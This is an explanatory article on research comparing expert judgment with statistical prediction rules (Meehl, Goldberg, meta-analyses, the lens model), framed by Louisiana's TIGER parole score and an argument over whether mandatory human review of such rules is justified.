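# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and the case against mandatory human review

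## Expert judgment, statistical rules and mandatory review

Psychologists and decision researchers have long compared clinical prediction, in which an expert thinks over the facts about a person, with actuarial prediction, which applies a fixed statistical procedure to those facts. Either method can be used to predict whether someone will repay a loan, pass a course or commit another crime. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the existing studies and found that the statistical procedures nearly always did about as well as the experts or better. Most later comparisons have found the same. Some people argue that if the procedure is more accurate, a law or an employer that requires a person to approve or overturn its output in every case will make the decisions worse.

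### A parole decision

Louisiana's corrections department gives prisoners a risk score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which sorts them into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica described two men with the same score and similar criminal histories. Alonzo Allen, serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, came before the parole board in 2021 with a moderate score. His warden praised his work on his addictions and the classes he had taken. A board member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, expected a hearing in September 2024. Two months before it, prison officials told him by letter that his moderate score now made him ineligible.

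The law had changed in between. Parole now requires both a low-risk designation and a unanimous board vote, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the official summary of the new statute.

Allen had stayed sober and kept to the terms of his parole for nearly four years when the reporters spoke to him. That is weak evidence about which method predicts better. If 40 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, the score can be right about the group and Allen could still be one of the 60 who do not. A statistical rule can also be more lenient than human judgment. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, compared the New York parole board's decisions with machine-learning forecasts of arrest. According to UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023), they estimated that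 the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, either overall or for violent felonies.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argued that a board cannot avoid choosing between the two methods by using both. The choice matters only when the methods disagree. In their example, an equation predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well, but the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly. The school cannot both admit him and turn him away, so someone has to settle which prediction counts.

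A board that treats the score as one factor among many has also made that choice. One former Louisiana member, a retired judge, told ProPublica that he put more weight on a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed programmes, and would not reject someone for a moderate score. He combined the score with the other evidence in his head, so the final prediction was his own.

### Judgment, rules and the facts they use

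Clinical judgment means combining the facts of a case in one's head, without a fixed procedure. The name comes from clinical psychology, but the term covers any profession, including parole boards, loan officers and admissions committees. A rule is any fixed procedure that turns the facts of a case into a prediction, from a points score that a clerk adds up to a machine-learning model. Two clerks who apply the same rule to the same facts get the same answer, barring slips. (Older papers call this "mechanical" prediction.)

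An actuarial rule is derived from the recorded outcomes of past cases. TIGER is an actuarial rule. *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an account from Louisiana State University, where the tool's developers worked, describes 15 years of records on what happened to more than 100,000 people after the state released them from prison. Grove and Meehl point out that every actuarial rule is mechanical, but some mechanical rules are not actuarial. A program that prints an interpretation of a personality test may follow instructions that an expert wrote without deriving them from recorded outcomes.

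Meehl's question concerns only how facts are combined, and none of these definitions restricts how they are gathered. Readers of this literature often confuse the two. A psychologist can interpret test scores impressionistically, and a formula can use a psychiatrist's impressions as inputs. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of its 30 items required clinical judgment, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. The psychiatrist's opinion on that counted toward the total like any other fact.

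Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a passage from Meehl's book about skilled judges who read initial interviews and rated several fairly complex factors in each. A crude index built from their ratings predicted the later assessment of each case reasonably well. When the same judges predicted that assessment directly from the interviews, their predictions had no validity, and they did not agree with one another. So a finding in favour of rules is no reason to stop employing people who can interview, because someone still has to supply the ratings.

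### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Statistical Prediction Versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates two conditions Meehl set for comparing the methods. The expert and the statistical rule should work from exactly the same data, and the rule's measured success should not come from fitting chance patterns in one sample.

The second condition needs explaining. Suppose that in a small sample of parolees, the three men from one county all happened to reoffend. A formula fitted to that sample will count the county against everybody who comes from it, and will do better on the old cases than on new ones. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which means testing the rule on cases that weren't used to build it. The index in Meehl's example had a correlation (explained below) of .62 with the outcome in the cases used to build it, and .52 in 47 new ones. Researchers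 can also give every factor the same weight in advance, which leaves little to fit, or use a sample so large that chance patterns hardly matter.

Researchers have often broken the same-data condition, usually to the expert's advantage. Dawes and colleagues distinguish cases in which the expert and the rule have identical information, one has everything the other has and more, their information partly overlaps, or they share none. In most studies, the expert had either the same information as the rule or all of that information and more. If an expert with extra information still does no better than the rule, the difference in information cannot explain away the result. If the expert does better, the result is ambiguous, because a rule that included the extra information might have beaten the expert. Results are even harder to interpret when the information partly overlaps, since whichever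 does better may have succeeded because of information the other lacked.

Identical data is the right condition for Meehl's question, but an agency deciding whether to keep its reviewers has a somewhat different question, because they may have information that its rule does not use. TIGER relies mostly on a prisoner's past, such as his age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. A parole board also hears what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself, which TIGER leaves out. Whether this information improves the board's predictions is an empirical question, but a study in which the board and TIGER used the same file could not answer it.

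### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of predictions that are correct. LSU reports a hit rate of at least 80% for TIGER, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced. Hit rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. LSU reports that between 42% and 47% of people released in Louisiana returned to prison within five years. If the tools' hit rates refer to the same outcome, predicting "will not return" for everybody would have been correct 53% to 58% of the time.

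A hit rate also doesn't show which mistakes a forecaster makes. In an invented example, three forecasters assess the same 100 candidates for parole, 20 of whom would commit a new crime if released. Each forecaster flags the people they consider dangerous.

| Forecaster | Dangerous, flagged (true positives) | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Dangerous, missed (false negatives) | Harmless, cleared (true negatives) | Hit rate | Correlation |
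| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 15 | 15 | 5 | 65 | 80% | .49 |
| Lenient | 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 80% | .25 |
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80% | undefined |

A false positive is a person the forecaster flagged who would have done no harm, and a false negative is a person the forecaster cleared who goes on to offend. All three forecasters are right in 80 of 100 cases, including the third, who reads no files.

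Correlation measures how closely predictions and outcomes move together. It runs from –1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one, and it also works for graded predictions such as a student's expected marks. For yes-or-no predictions, it is a fraction. The numerator is the true positives times the true negatives, minus the false positives times the false negatives. The denominator is the square root of the product of four totals: everyone flagged, everyone cleared, everyone dangerous and everyone harmless. For the strict forecaster that is (15 × 65 – 15 × 5) / √(30 × 70 × 20 × 80), or about .49. The forecaster who flags nobody has no correlation, because those predictions never vary. Correlations in this field tend to be low. Dawes and colleagues put the best statistical models for most of the human outcomes they discuss at about .3 or .4, so a rule can beat an expert and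 still often be wrong.

Even correlation does not show which forecaster to prefer, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a missed offender counts three times as heavily as a harmless person kept in prison. The weighted errors then total 30 for the strict forecaster, 50 for the lenient one and 60 for flagging nobody. If keeping a harmless person in prison counts three times as heavily instead, the totals are 50, 30 and 20, and the ranking reverses.

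The problem goes back to the first study of this kind, where looking only at predictions of success would have wrongly favored the experts over the statistical rule. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted the outcome of parole in Illinois by counting 21 factors for or against each man. In Meehl's account, which Pollock quotes, 76% of the count's predictions of success were correct, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were correct 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also set some cases aside as doubtful, while the count covered everybody.

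### Kinds of human review

Mandatory review is a legal or organisational requirement that a person approve, or be able to change, the rule's output in every case before it takes effect. An override is a decision by the reviewer that differs from the rule's recommendation.

An objection to mandatory review need not apply to other ways of involving people. A rule can advise the person who makes the decision. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions (2017)* examines such an arrangement in Pennsylvania, where the parole board used the forecasts to inform its release decisions. With advice, there is no decision until the person makes one, whereas a mandatory reviewer starts with a decision that stands unless he changes it. With appeal on request, the rule's output takes effect, and a person reviews the case only if someone affected asks. An audit examines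 many past cases together and usually leads to a change in the rule. Grove and Meehl suggested something like this when they proposed that a clinic using a borrowed formula have someone tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

Mandatory review does not guarantee that the reviewer changes anything. Dawes and colleagues cite a study of Pennsylvania parole in the late 1970s, in which the board made the final decision on recommendations from its own interviewers. The board departed from those recommendations in one case out of 743.

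Under Louisiana's present hybrid system, the board reviews every release, but nobody reviews a refusal that rests on the score. The board can therefore catch dangerous people the score missed but cannot release harmless people the score flagged. ProPublica later counted 185 prisoners paroled in the governor's first two years, against 858 in the two years before. The score is only one cause of that fall. The law also tightened other conditions, the governor appointed five of the board's seven members, and an earlier reform had already released many of the easier cases. In May 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm. Critics of mandatory review should be wary of claiming Louisiana as their model, because the state still requires review of every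 release.

### The argument against mandatory review

Grove and Meehl ended their article by calling it unethical to use the less accurate of two methods where so much is at stake. They were writing about the choice of a method, though, and a requirement that somebody check the method's output is a further matter. To get from their conclusion to one about mandatory review takes four premises:

1. The rule is at least as accurate as the expert.
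2. The accuracy that researchers measured is the accuracy that matters in use.
3. A reviewer who may override the rule does not raise accuracy.
4. No other purpose of review outweighs the accuracy lost.

If all four hold, neither the law nor an employer should require a person to review every case. This conclusion still allows appeals, audits, and the use of experts to gather the facts.

The argument includes premise 2 because studies can measure only recorded outcomes. Parole rules predict recorded arrests or returns to prison, and Dawes and colleagues note that recorded offences are a small minority of those people commit.

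Premise 3 does not follow from premise 1. An expert who does worse than the rule over all cases might still improve its results by overriding it in a few well-chosen ones, such as those with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take into account (a "broken-leg case"). Premise 4 depends on whether overrides reduce accuracy or merely fail to improve it. If they reduce it, then dignity, accountability or whatever else review provides has to be worth that loss. If they merely fail to help, no accuracy is lost, and the only reason to drop review is to save time and money.

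"Studies comparing experts with rules", "Why rules beat experts given the same facts" and "Tasks where experts match or beat rules" cover the evidence on premise 1. "When measured accuracy misleads" covers premise 2. "When overriding a rule improves accuracy", "Overrides by judges, recruiters and officials" and "Experts working with AI systems, chiefly in medicine" cover premise 3. "What review laws require and the reasons besides accuracy" covers premise 4, and "Using human judgment without reviewing every case" covers the alternatives to reviewing everything.

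## Studies comparing experts with rules

The evidence that rules are at least as accurate as experts begins with Burgess's parole study. Burgess gave each man one point for every favourable factor out of 21, including his age, type of offence, criminal record and whether he had held a job. The totals separated the men well at the extremes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

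The comparison with the prison psychiatrists was closer, since in Meehl's figures the psychiatrists predicted success more accurately than the count of favourable factors did. Meehl reports that 76% of the count's predictions of success and 69% of its predictions of failure were correct, while Recht reports 86% and 51%. The difference probably comes from the cut-off. Recht's version predicts success for anyone with at least ten favourable factors. A lower cut-off classes more doubtful men as likely successes, so a smaller share of those predictions come true, but the men still classed as failures are the worst risks, and a larger share of them fail. At Recht's cut-off, the count equals or beats both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction.

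Accounts of Burgess's study disagree on the number of cases and psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl say that he had 3,000 cases, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and that three psychiatrists took part. Meehl's book says there were two psychiatrists and 1,000 cases, a figure that Grove and Meehl call a slip. Accounts also disagree on how Burgess decided which facts were favourable, which matters more. Grove and Meehl write that he relied on expert opinion. Other accounts say he gave a point to every category of men whose violation rate was below average in those same records, which would mean that he tested the rule on the cases he had used to build it. With so many cases and no weights to fit, this probably made the rule look only slightly more accurate than it was.

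### Meehl's review of 1954

Meehl found about 20 comparisons for his book. In one, published in 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin had college counsellors predict the grades of first-year students. An equation predicted the same students' grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as notes from a preliminary interview, scores on tests of personality and vocational interests, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed the student themselves.

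For women, the two methods predicted about equally well, with correlations of .70 for the equation and .69 for the counsellors. For men, the equation did better, at .45 against .35. Even with interviews and extra tests, the counsellors did not predict better than an equation with two terms. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) later compiled these figures in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*.

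The 1941 electroshock scale, whose items were mostly psychiatrists' impressions, beat the psychiatric staff by a much wider margin. Grove and Meehl give results for five grades of outcome. Among patients who recovered fully, the scale had predicted the outcome correctly for 90% and the staff for 52%. Among those who improved only slightly, the scale was correct for 46% and the staff for 34%. Over all 343 patients, that works out at about 81% for the scale and 45% for the staff. A staff meeting also judged how each treatment had turned out, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this raised the psychiatrists' score. Phyllis Wittman, who created the scale, set its weights by judgment after reading earlier studies rather than deriving them from outcomes in her sample, so her rule was mechanical but not optimal.

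Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method did as well as the experts or better in every study in the set. Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but it became a tie after a critic showed in 1955 that its authors had inflated their test statistics. Meehl's stated thesis was milder than this tally and left open the possibility that clinicians do better at some tasks. In a passage that Sines (1970) quotes, he wrote that there was "no convincing reason to assume" that rules and clinicians' creativity were equally suited to any given task, or that their relative merits were the same from one task to another.

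The book provoked many more studies. Grove and Meehl roughly summarize the studies from those years as finding the rule significantly better in about three fifths of cases and the methods about equal in the rest. A study with few cases will often find no significant difference even where one exists, so "equal" can mean that the methods were close or that the study was too small to tell.

### Goldberg's 29 judges

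The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested experts on a task that Meehl had picked out and that should have suited them. They had to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire that yields scores on a set of scales. Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, while neurosis was the term for milder conditions such as chronic anxiety. Psychologists who used the test believed that the two groups differed in how their scores combined, so that a high score on one scale meant different things depending on the others. If they were right, adding up the scales would be a poor substitute for reading the whole profile of scores.

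Meehl collected profiles of 861 patients whom seven hospitals and clinics had clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. He had 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then compared their ratings with many formulas. The one that became famous adds the scores for lying, paranoia and schizophrenia, subtracts those for hysteria and psychasthenia (roughly, obsessive worry), and classes the patient as psychotic if the total reaches a fixed cut-off.

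*Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs* (Goldberg, 1965) compared judges with a formula at classifying patients as psychotic or neurotic. The formula was right 70% of the time. The judges averaged 62%, and the best judge reached 67%. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53% of the time, since 47% were psychotic. The average judge beat that baseline by 9 percentage points, and the formula beat it by 17.

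*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), a later paper that used the same data to build statistical models of the judges, gives the results for each clinic as correlations with the hospital's diagnosis.

| Sample | Patients | Formula | Average judge | Best judge in that sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 92 | .39 | .43 | .56 |
| B | 77 | .45 | .16 | .32 |
| C | 103 | .42 | .26 | .45 |
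| D | 42 | .46 | .15 | .43 |
| E | 181 | .27 | .20 | .34 |
| F | 166 | .42 | .20 | .33 |
| G | 200 | .56 | .43 | .55 |
| All | 861 | .44 | .28 | .39 |

The average judge was more accurate than the formula at one clinic and less accurate at six. The best judge beat the formula at three clinics, but this was not the same person each time, and nobody could have known in advance who it would be. Over all 861 patients, no judge matched the formula. The average of all 29 judges' ratings for each patient correlated .35 with the diagnosis, which was better than the typical judge but worse than the formula. Because Goldberg tried so many formulas, the success of the best one may be partly due to luck. Luck probably matters less than the number of formulas might suggest, though, because this one has no fitted weights and beat the average judge at nearly every clinic.

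Goldberg also gave some of the judges feedback, which clinicians seldom get on their diagnoses. In training sessions with further profiles, he told them the correct diagnosis straight after each answer. After about 4,000 practice judgments, none had reached the formula's 70% on the test cases.

The study has two limitations. It judged accuracy against diagnoses that other clinicians had made. It also left out patients whose diagnosis was unclear, so both methods would presumably have done worse on an ordinary caseload.

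### Parole, loans and graduate school

Later researchers repeated the comparison in settings closer to those where people now debate human review. The Pennsylvania parole interviewers, whose recommendations the board almost never changed, had also rated each prisoner's prognosis and risk of future crime. Researchers followed the parolees for a year, during which about a quarter absconded, broke their parole conditions or faced a new charge. Dawes and colleagues report that none of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes; the highest correlation was .06. A model using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year inside) reached a correlation of .22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the seriousness of the crime correlated .27 with the interviewers' rating of a man's potential for assault and .45 with whether he had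 ever used heroin.

The interviewers had the background facts. However, the follow-up covered only people whom the board had released, nearly always on an interviewer's recommendation. The interviewers had therefore already removed many of the cases they thought worst, which probably lowers their measured accuracy more than the model's. The model was also a poor predictor, since a correlation of .22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

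Bank loan officers did better than the parole interviewers but worse than a statistical method. They looked at financial information on 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years, and identified the bankrupt ones with 74% accuracy, compared with 82% for the statistical method.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes studied graduate admissions in his own department at the University of Oregon. Undergraduate grades alone predicted success in the programme better than the admissions committee did, although the committee had much more information. Dawes also found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee had rejected and none of those it had accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included some below it who had other strengths. His colleagues didn't notice,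 and none of them rated any of those applicants highly enough to admit. This result supported the use of the cut-off to save the committee work, but it could not show that the applicants below the cut-off would have done badly, because none of them enrolled.

### Pooling 136 studies

Any list of examples raises the suspicion that someone chose the examples. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, tried to include everything. They searched for studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or something about health and reported the accuracy of at least one expert method and one mechanical method. Grove and Meehl, who published a summary before the full paper appeared, describe what the team threw out:

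- studies in which the two methods predicted for different people, including those that let the expert skip hard cases
- studies in which each side had information that the other lacked
- studies that gave no usable figure for accuracy, such as those reporting only that the methods did not differ significantly

The remaining 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons of experts with rules. The experts included psychologists, physicians, social workers, and members of parole boards and admissions committees. In most studies they had all the information the rule used and more, and the rule never had more information than they did.

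The studies measured accuracy in different ways, so the team converted the results to a common scale. For each study they took the median difference between the methods and counted it as clear if it was at least 0.1. In the middle of the range, 0.1 is about 9 or 10 points of hit rate, such as 60% against 50% or 79% against 70%. For correlations, it is the difference between .57 and .50. Recht and some other writers give the threshold as about five percentage points, but that is enough only when accuracy is already around 90%.

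By this standard, 63 studies clearly favoured the rule, 65 were near ties and 8 clearly favoured the expert. (The advance summary had 64, 64 and 8.) If the methods were equally good, the 71 clear results should have split roughly evenly. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. The share of studies in which they clearly did better ranged from 33% to 47%, depending on the analysis.

The team hoped to find the kinds of task in which experts excel but found none, since the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Training and experience made almost no difference to how experts fared against the rule. The kind of rule made some difference, with formulas that used fitted weights doing best and plain sums of raw scores doing less well. Experts fell further behind when the information included a clinical interview. This counts against defending parole hearings on the ground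 that the board gets to meet the prisoner, though the result concerns predictive accuracy and a hearing may have other purposes.

### How to count a tie

Nearly half of these comparisons, 65 of 136, are near ties. Popular accounts of the finding tend to omit this, but "rules rarely lose to experts" is a much better summary than "rules beat experts." The true share of ties may be higher, because the team had to exclude papers that reported no significant difference without giving numbers.

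Advocates of rules count a tie with experts in their favour, mostly because rules are cheaper. Meehl estimated from staff time that reaching a decision by case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under a psychologist's supervision. Advocates also point out that the experts usually had more information.

Grove and Meehl themselves give a case where the cost argument fails. In the mid-1990s, a commercial service charged about $30 to interpret one MMPI profile by computer. A clinician paid $30 an hour usually took 10 to 40 minutes to interpret a profile, which cost $5 to $20. If the two are equally accurate, the clinician is better value.

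Premise 1 holds even where experts and rules are equally accurate. But in those cases review can do only limited harm, because even an organisation that let its experts decide everything would lose little accuracy.

### Counselling, hiring and admissions

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) published a second meta-analysis, on when counselling psychologists should use formulas. In their strictest sample, of 48 results, statistical methods had a 13% advantage in accuracy. According to Recht, 52% of those results favoured the statistical method, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured the clinician. Clinicians did slightly better than in the larger review, but 10% of 48 is only about five results. The size of the gap depended on what was being predicted, the type of formula, the setting and how much information the clinician and the formula each had.

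Kuncel and colleagues looked only at predictions about employees and students, and found 17 studies with 25 separate samples. They matched the information available to the expert and the formula as closely as they could, and never let the formula use anything the expert lacked.

| What was predicted | Formula | Expert judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion | .42 | .36 |
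| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The gap for job performance is large, even though the assessors knew the jobs and the organisations and often had more information about the applicant than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that, for an employer that hires three applicants in ten, combining the evidence by judgment instead of by formula loses a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the selection process would bring. The gap for other academic outcomes, such as finishing the degree, is negligible, and the figure for experts comes from only 161 students.

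Some of the formulas' advantage is an artefact, because many of the studies fitted the weights to a small sample and did not cross-validate them. In one sample of 35 employees, a formula that drew on interviews, tests and work exercises reached .78, against .35 for the assessors. Kuncel and colleagues estimated how far such figures would fall if the formulas were applied to new applicants. Under their strictest correction, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse.

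Eight of the samples avoid this problem because the researchers gave every factor the same weight. All eight come from employment, and in each the formula's correlation was higher than the experts', by between .07 and .17. These gaps are smaller than the largest in the collection but more trustworthy. Experts predicted better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, where faculty ratings of 38 students correlated .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula.

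At least one later meta-analysis found experts more accurate than rules. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies that compared physicians with scoring systems in the first 24 hours after a patient's admission. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a forecaster predicts death for a patient who will die, divided by the same odds for one who will survive. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times as high as the scoring systems', with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.08. Neither method was more than moderately accurate. Physicians at the bedside can see things that a score leaves out, so the two were not compared on identical data, but a hospital choosing between them would still have had reason to prefer its physicians.

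### Objections to the comparisons

The psychologist Robert Holt criticised this research for decades, starting with *Clinical and Statistical Prediction* (1958). He argued that the studies compared statistics at their best with clinicians at their worst. The people who built the formulas had first studied the outcome, found which facts were related to it and often checked the formula on new cases. The clinicians tended to get a file and have to predict something outside their normal work, such as a student's grades. Holt called this naive clinical prediction. He wanted studies to test sophisticated clinical prediction, in which clinicians also first studied what success in the task required and refined their methods on earlier cases.

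This complaint was fair for some of the early studies but fits the later evidence less well. Parole interviewers and loan officers were doing their ordinary jobs, and the assessors in the hiring studies knew the positions they were filling. If lack of preparation were the main problem, experience and training should have narrowed the gap in the pooled results, but they barely did. Goldberg's judges got the feedback that Holt thought clinicians had been denied, and it was not enough to close the gap. The remedy also has a weakness, because whatever clinicians learn from research into which facts predict an outcome could go into the formula too.

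Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician deals with one person. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he is certain either to reoffend or not to, and someone who knew all the causes in his case could say which. Grove and Meehl reply that nobody knows all the causes. They imagine a dictator forcing a prisoner to play Russian roulette and letting him choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner will play only once and will either live or die, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds.

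They concede that statistics alone do not settle which group's rate to use for a patient. Each patient belongs to many groups at once, by age, diagnosis, history and so on, and the rate of suicide or recovery differs from group to group. But a clinician who reasons from experience has the same problem, since he has to decide which of his past patients this one resembles.

Some practitioners accept that formulas predict better than other clinicians but think they themselves are exceptions. Grove and Meehl ask them to imagine 20 studies with five clinicians in each, in which one or two of the hundred beat the formula. A clinician who has never kept a record of his predictions has no reason to think he is one of them. An agency can make the same mistake about its staff.

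Grove and Meehl accept that a formula will probably lose some accuracy when it is used on a different population from the one it was developed on. But if it beat clinicians by 20 points in several places, a loss of 10 points would still leave it ahead, unless the local clinicians were far better than those in the studies or the local patients were very unusual. They add that clinicians have the same problem, since a psychologist who trained in one city and now works in another uses habits of judgment that nobody has tested on the new patients.

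## Why rules beat experts given the same facts

An expert can know which facts matter and still predict worse than a formula that uses the same facts. He may judge identical cases differently on different days, weigh the facts poorly, overlook how common the outcome is, or never find out whether he was right. Researchers can measure the effects of inconsistency and poor weighting separately, using an equation from the study of perception.

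### The lens-model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. People cannot see what they want to know, such as tomorrow's temperature or a patient's intelligence, so they infer it from facts they can see, called cues. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) describe an early clinical use of this idea. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond compared ten clinical psychologists' estimates of 78 patients' IQs with the patients' scores on a standard test. The psychologists based their estimates on four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the median correlation between their estimates and the test scores was .47.

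To find out what limits a judge's accuracy, a researcher fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the judge's answers. Both are linear, which means that they multiply each cue by a fixed weight and add up the results. The lens-model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 – Re²) × (1 – Rs²))

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's answers and the outcomes. The other terms are also correlations:

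- **Re** (predictability) is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that predicts them. It is low when the cues say little about the outcome.
- **Rs** (consistency) is the correlation between the judge's answers and the formula that predicts those answers. It is 1 if he weights the cues in exactly the same way every time.
- **G** (matching) is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge's weights order the cases much as the best weights would.
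- **C** is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judge's answers that the formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something useful that a linear formula misses, such as a telling combination of cues.

The term with C is usually small, so accuracy is roughly G × Re × Rs. Suppose a parole interviewer has a G of .9 and an Rs of .7, and the files he reads have an Re of .6. His accuracy is .9 × .6 × .7, or about .38. Perfect consistency alone would raise it to .54, while perfect weights alone would raise it only to .42. With both, his accuracy would be .60, the most a linear formula could achieve with those files.

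People who dislike formulas often blame them for the variation they leave unexplained. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes telling a dean that a formula's predictions correlated .4 with students' later success, while the admissions committee's correlated .2. The dean replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that the dean had no reason to think anyone could predict the other 84%.

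*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) summarizes lens-model results from 259 tasks (249 in the 2008 published version). On average, judges' accuracy was .55, the match between their weighting of the cues and the best linear weighting (G) was .81, the consistency with which they applied their own weights (Rs) was .80, and the linear predictability of the outcome from the cues (Re) was .79. Judges weighted the cues less well when they had more of them. G averaged .88 in tasks with two or three cues and .71 in tasks with more, and a parole file has many more than three. However, about four fifths of the tasks were done in laboratories, so the averages may not describe professionals at work.

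A judge can have a low Rs because he is erratic or because he reliably applies a complicated pattern that a linear formula cannot reproduce. Dawes and colleagues therefore divide judgments into a random part, a part that a linear formula can predict, and a reliable remainder that might reflect intuition. They report that only the linear part is related to accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth's figures are somewhat more favorable to experts, with an average C of .17 in tasks with experts and .03 in tasks with novices. Some of the experts' C may reflect information that they had and the researchers left out of their formulas.

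### Models of judges

The formula that predicts a judge's answers can also replace him. It applies his weights the same way every time, so Rs in the equation becomes 1 and accuracy becomes G × Re. The term with C disappears because 1 – Rs² is now zero, which means the model leaves out whatever the judge noticed beyond the linear formula. The parole interviewer in the example would need a C above about .28 to predict better than a model of himself.

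Goldberg built a model of each of the 29 psychologists who had rated the MMPI profiles. Dawes reports that 26 of the models predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologists they were based on. The gain was small, from an average correlation of .28 to .31. It was much larger in a study of 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois, who predicted other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each. The average correlation rose from .33 for the graduate students to .50 for their models, and every model did better than the student it was based on.

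Dawes knew of one published case in which experts beat models of their own judgments. Bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then noticed that many of the financial ratios in the data had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than the officers or their models did on average. Only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

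*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. "Bootstrapping" here means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of .07. The gain was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from –.07 to .10. These gains are estimates from the lens-model equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases can establish how well such models predict.

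If .03 is about right, inconsistency explains less of the experts' disadvantage than the worked example might suggest. Experts' predictions of job performance trailed the formulas' by .16 in the hiring studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled. The tasks were different, so .03 can't simply be subtracted from .16, but poor weighting probably accounts for more of that gap than inconsistency does.

### The pathologists' ratings

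The clearest case of poor weighting comes from a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors could not then treat. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant and rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients eventually died, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived.

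The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the ratings of the nine features did predict survival, though only modestly. So the pathologists had seen relevant details in the slides, but lost that information when they combined those details in their heads into an overall rating.

Inconsistency does not explain this result. Kaufmann and Wittmann estimate that replacing the pathologists with models of their own overall ratings would have lowered their accuracy by .01. The models would have copied the pathologists' weights, which were the problem. The pathologists may have been judging something other than survival, since Einhorn asked them about severity and not how many months each patient would live. But a severity rating that is unrelated to how soon patients die is not much use for a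 prognosis.

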